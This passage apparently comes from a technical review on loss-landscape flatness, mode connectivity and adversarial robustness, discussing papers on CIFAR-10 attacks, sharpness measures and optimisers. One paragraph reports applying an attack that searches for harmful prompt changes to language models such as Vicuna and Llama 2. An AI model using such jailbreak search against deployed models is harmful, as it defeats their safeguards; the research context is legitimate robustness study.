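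A minimum with an unused ReLU neuron therefore lies on a flat curve and is not isolated. Some of the 763 minima in the Iris survey may lie on such curves. This would not distort the plot of energy against sensitivity, because all the networks on a curve have the same energy and compute the same function.

The trick fails with tanh, since scaling a tanh neuron's input does not scale its output by the same factor. Mehta and colleagues studied exclusive-or networks with tanh and a penalty on every weight and bias, and the minima of those networks are separate points with a definite order. The order matters less as networks grow. Draxler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small network had high barriers between minima with three hidden neurons, but the barriers disappeared when more neurons were added. The image networks that Draxler and colleagues trained also had a weight penalty,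 so a penalty alone does not keep minima separate.

### A barrier in the loss under attack

A path of low clean loss can pass through networks that are much easier to attack than those at its ends. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG, a network of 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers. Instead of an elastic band, they used a smooth curve between the two sets of weights w₁ and w₂:

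w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1

Training adjusts only θ, which controls how the curve bends. Each step picks a random t, computes the ordinary cross-entropy of the network w(t), and changes θ to reduce it. After 100 passes through the training data, Zhao and colleagues attacked nine evenly spaced networks on the curve, using ten steps of projected gradient descent with an l∞ bound of 8/255. They attacked each network separately on the whole test set.

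The clean loss had no barrier for any pair of networks, but the loss under attack did. Zhao and colleagues then trained the curves again, this time on adversarial examples:

| Networks at the two ends | Curve trained on ordinary images | Curve trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinarily trained | Small barrier under attack | No barrier |
| One ordinarily, one adversarially trained | Clear barrier | Barrier remains |
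| Both adversarially trained | Clear barrier | No barrier |

They show the heights of the barriers in graphs and do not state them as numbers.

The pair with two adversarially trained endpoints is the most informative. Both endpoints are robust, and the networks between them have a similar clean loss but are less robust. Training the curve on ordinary images reduces robustness because the clean loss does not keep the curve in the robust region. In the mixed pair, the adversarially trained endpoint is more robust despite its higher clean error, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis about minima predicts.

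These experiments show that a low clean loss is not enough to make a network robust. They are weaker evidence about how well loss predicts robustness among normally trained networks, because the networks in the middle of a curve were found by a special search.

Loss under attack also differs from robust error. If a successful attack leaves the correct class's score 5 below another class's, the loss is about 5. Doubling all the scores raises the loss to about 10 without changing any predicted label. A barrier in this loss can therefore reflect more wrong answers, greater confidence in wrong answers, or both.

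To try to explain the differences in robustness, Zhao and colleagues computed the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input image rather than the weights. This Hessian describes how the loss bends as the image changes. Its largest eigenvalue closely followed the loss under attack along the curve, but did not always follow the error rate under attack.

Their proof of this relationship has a gap. They approximate the loss under attack as the clean loss plus terms for its slope and curvature with respect to the input. They then argue that only the curvature changes along the path, because a constant clean loss implies a slope of constant length. But two networks can have the same loss at an image and different slopes there. If the loss at every nearby image were also constant along the path, the loss under attack would be constant too, and there would be no barrier to explain. The evidence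 for the correlation is therefore experimental.

Networks on one curve can also share weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues made adversarial examples for a network at one end and tested them on the averaged output of randomly chosen networks on the curve. The attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 79%.

*Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) extends the experiment to networks trained against different attacks. It connects a network trained under an l∞ bound to one trained under an l2 bound by a curve of low clean loss, but finds no networks along the curve with good robustness to several kinds of perturbation. The paper instead trains the curve on a mixture of attacks, so the training objective again includes robustness.

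### Why flatness might help

Flatness measures how little the loss changes when the weights change. It is related to robustness against an attacker's changes to the input because each layer multiplies its weights by its input, so changing the input can have the same effect on the layer's output as changing the weights.

In the linear example from the first section, the attack lowered the score from 0.5 to −0.06 by moving the input. Changing the weights from (3, −4) to (2.104, −4.448) while keeping the input at (0.5, 0.25) also gives −0.06. If no weight change of this size could noticeably affect the loss on this input, the attack could not have succeeded.

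The argument is weaker for a whole dataset. Flatness usually describes how the average loss responds to the same weight change on every example. But an attacker can perturb each input differently, which corresponds to a different weight change for each input. So the average loss can be flat even if some examples are each vulnerable to a different weight change.

### Sharpness depends on the scale of the weights

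A more basic difficulty is that two networks can compute the same function and have very different sharpness. A network with one hidden ReLU neuron outputs w₁w₂ for the input 1 when w₁ is positive. If the correct output is 1 and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. Sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is w₁² + w₂² at these points. It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both networks give the same output for every input.

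Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to build equivalent ReLU networks with arbitrarily sharper minima. A weight penalty limits the problem because it favours weights (1, 1) over (10, 0.1). The networks in the Iris survey had such a penalty, but two minima of the same penalised objective can still differ in overall weight scale.

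*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) describes an adversarially trained network whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1,990. Scaling the network's weights up reduced the eigenvalue to 505, and scaling them down increased it to 7,936, without affecting robustness. If doubling the weights leaves a network's function unchanged, every second derivative with respect to them falls by a factor of four, close to the measured changes. The paper also reports no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness across networks.

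A common remedy is to measure weight changes relative to the weights. For example, each layer may change by up to 1% of its own norm, so a layer with weights ten times as large may change ten times as much. This makes the measure independent of each layer's scale. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling the weights of single neurons can still change such measures without changing the function the network computes.

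### Flatness in adversarial training

The first clear evidence that flatness and robustness are correlated came from adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) reports that after 200 passes through the training data, an 18-layer network correctly classified 84% of the attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% of the attacked test images. Robustness on test images peaked at pass 103. Until then, the loss on attacked images was flat around the current weights. Afterwards, it became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew.

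Two earlier studies had not found this connection. They attacked the original network once and reused the same adversarial examples after changing its weights. These examples were less effective against the changed networks, so the loss around the original weights looked flatter than it was. Wu and colleagues ran a new attack after every change.

Their training method, adversarial weight perturbation, explicitly looks for flat regions. Each update has four steps:

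1. Attack the images in the current batch.
2. Change the weights in the direction that most increases the average loss on these images, by at most a fixed fraction of each layer's norm.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights.
4. Undo the change, then use the gradient to update the original weights.

Wu and colleagues report that flattening the loss around a network's weights consistently improved several forms of adversarial training. But the flattest network in their comparison, which was trained with early stopping, was not the most robust. It had the smallest gap between training and test robustness, yet it resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images. Flatness can help robustness carry over to new images, but the network must first be robust on its training images.

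In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), small weight perturbations somewhat improved the best robustness reached during training, but large ones clearly reduced it. The paper attributes most of the method's benefit to a reduction in robust overfitting, and suggests that a network under large weight perturbations has to use capacity to resist them.

Stutz and colleagues compared a much wider range of adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. For each network they calculated

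average loss on attacked images after a random weight change − loss on attacked images before it

with a new attack after each change. The random change to each layer could be up to half the layer's norm. A second version of the measure used the worst weight change instead of a random one, and had to keep the changes much smaller, since changes of only 0.5% of a layer's norm already raised the loss quickly.

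Networks with a lower loss on attacked test images generally had flatter loss landscapes, both across methods and during a single training run. The relationship was stronger when flatness was measured with random weight changes than with worst-case ones. Adversarial weight perturbation gave a landscape that was flat in random directions but looked very sharp in the worst directions when plotted, even though the method trains against such directions.

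Part of this correlation may again come from the scale of the scores. A network that is very confident in its wrong answers has a high loss on attacked images, and small weight changes can then greatly change that loss. Stutz and colleagues found that loss and error under attack can change by different amounts. Late in training, the average loss on attacked test images reached about 4, well above the 2.3 expected from random guessing among ten classes. Training with softened or partly random labels reduced this loss considerably but did not reduce the error under attack as much.

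This evidence is also about a different loss landscape from the one in the Iris survey. Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images, and they warn that the flatness of the loss on clean images "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness".

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Another method, sharpness-aware minimisation, uses no adversarial examples. It searches for flat regions of the clean loss, where the loss on ordinary images stays low even after the worst small change to the weights. Researchers developed it to improve accuracy on new data.

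Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, report that sharpness-aware minimisation made networks more robust than standard training did, without reducing clean accuracy. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a notable improvement in robustness over standard optimisers such as Adam. Adversarial training made networks more robust still, but with lower clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues suggest that sharpness-aware minimisation could replace adversarial training in some settings, since it needs less computation.

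These results support a link between flatness of the clean loss and robustness, contrary to the warning from Stutz and colleagues. But the results come from comparing training methods that differ in more than the flatness of the final network. The 2024 paper argues instead that robustness improves because the method leads the network to implicitly learn features that are harder for an attacker to change. To isolate flatness, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else about the network the same.

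### A bound on the loss under attack

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025) makes the link between input changes and weight changes precise for the last layer of a network. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer multiplies them by a weight matrix w to get the scores. The paper uses a measure called relative sharpness, the squared norm of w times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues for that layer. For the cross-entropy on one example, this equals

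κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives class j. Multiplying the sum of the eigenvalues by the squared norm of w removes some of the dependence on scale, and the formula takes very little computation.

The bound follows in three steps. If the features have a Lipschitz constant L, an input change of length δ moves them by at most Lδ. If the features have length at least r, this is at most a fraction Lδ/r of their length, and some change to w of the same relative size has the same effect on the scores. A Taylor expansion then shows how much such a weight change can raise the loss. For inputs of length at most 1, k classes and m features, the paper states that at a minimum the increase is at most

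L²κδ² / (2r²) + k·m·L⁶δ³ / (24r³)

A flatter network has a smaller first term. The second term does not depend on flatness, so even a perfectly flat network has only a limited guarantee. The smoothness condition is demanding because doubling L multiplies the second term by 64. Flatness therefore helps only if the earlier layers do not turn small input changes into large feature changes.

The expansion also has a gradient term, which the paper drops because the network is at a minimum. At a minimum, the average gradient over the training data is zero, but the gradients for individual examples need not be zero. The dropped term is small only for examples that the network fits confidently.

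As stated, the second term also omits the size of w, and a small example violates the bound. Suppose the features are the two input values, so L = 1, and the two classes have scores of 1,000x₂ and −1,000x₂. The input (0.9, 0.01) has a margin of 20, so its loss and gradient are almost zero and κ is about 0.007. Lowering x₂ by 0.02 makes the margin −20 and raises the loss to 20. With r = 0.9, the formula limits the increase to less than 0.00001. The weight change in the Taylor expansion is proportional to ‖w‖, so the third-order term should contain ‖w‖³. Adding this factor raises the limit to about 5,000, which is correct but too loose to be informative.

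The correction matters because increasing a confident network's scores can make the network flatter. The paper's experiments scaled the scores by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, and tracked a weak attack with an l2 bound of 0.025 on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. The unscaled network still classified 90.33% of the attacked test images correctly.

With larger factors, the loss rose much less under this attack for most images. Along the path of an attack, it stayed almost constant for longer, then rose sharply. Suppose an attack on a two-class network moves an example's margin from 2 to 1 and then to −1. The loss goes from 0.13 to 0.31 to 1.31. If we multiply the scores by 10, it goes from almost zero to 0.00005 to 10. The label flips at the same point in both networks, although the second looks much more stable until then.

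The experiment therefore varies flatness without varying robustness in the usual sense. It supports the paper's narrower claim that flatness limits how fast the loss rises close to an example. The paper also reports that examples in flatter surroundings had a wider region of nearly constant loss for a fixed network. Since κ is small when the network is confident, this may mostly show that examples with large margins lie further from the decision boundary.

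### Flat regions full of wrong answers

The formula for κ contains the predicted probabilities but not the correct label, so by this measure a network is flat wherever it is confident, whether or not its prediction is correct. With two classes, the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 0.5 when both have a probability of 0.5, and about 0.002 when one has a probability of 0.999.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues had already observed the consequence in *The Uncanny Valley* (2024). They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent under an l∞ bound of 8/255, and computed the relative sharpness at the current image at every step.

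On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third attack step, then fell to almost zero while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. All four architectures showed this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in very flat ones.

The peak marks the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Walter and colleagues call the flat region beyond it the uncanny valley. The network is confidently wrong there, and small changes to an adversarial example leave it adversarial, so an attacker who reaches this region does not need to be precise.

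Adversarial training moved these flat regions further away. Walter and colleagues trained networks with l∞ bounds from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them for 20 steps with a bound of 12/255. As the training bound increased, sharpness peaked later in the attack, and for networks trained with bounds above 5/255 it stayed high to the end. A stronger attack, with a bound of 24/255 and 50 steps, also reached flat regions in adversarially trained networks. The more robust networks were also sharper around the original images, so greater flatness there did not mean greater robustness in this comparison.

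Walter and colleagues repeated the test on three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, with an attack that searches for a harmful change to the prompt. Sharpness rose and then fell in some runs, but it rarely came close to zero. They attribute this to the weakness of the attacks, since text changes in discrete steps and an attacker cannot follow a gradient as freely as with an image.

Flatness by this measure depends partly on the loss. As a network fits a training example better, the probability of the wrong classes falls roughly in proportion to the loss, and κ usually falls with it. Networks with a lower clean loss therefore tend to look flatter at their training examples. If they were also more robust, we could attribute this to flatness or to the lower loss only with a comparison that holds the other fixed.

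### How the optimiser selects among minima

The training method affects both how low the training loss gets and the shape of the loss landscape around the solution. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, in batches of 64 images, with a version of L-BFGS that uses the full training set at every step. They trained four small networks on MNIST: a fully connected one, a convolutional one, a recurrent one that reads the image in pieces, and an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs it.

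For each network and method, Yu and Morozov started from 75 random settings and kept the 48 results with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than the other method. Except in the autoencoder, its loss on test images rose sharply if training continued past the point where that loss was lowest. When they stopped both methods at their lowest test loss, the two performed about equally well.

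They then searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions from each set. Their method starts with a straight line, adds ten sine waves in weight space, and adjusts the waves to reduce the total loss at 50 points. The barriers between L-BFGS solutions were higher than those between solutions from stochastic gradient descent, again except in the autoencoder. The L-BFGS solutions were also further apart.

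Yu and Morozov interpret this as evidence that L-BFGS settles in deeper, sharper and more isolated minima. They infer the sharpness from the barriers and do not measure the Hessian. Their objective has no weight penalty, so training can keep lowering the classification networks' loss by enlarging their weights. The L-BFGS weights were indeed more spread out, and some of the contrast may arise because one method got closer to zero loss, not because the two methods found different kinds of minima.

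They did not attack any of the networks, and "robust" in their conclusion means performing well on new data. Still, the result matters for the Iris survey, which used L-BFGS for every local minimisation. If L-BFGS also finds deep minima in that survey that stochastic gradient descent does not reach, a trend among the 763 networks may not hold for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.
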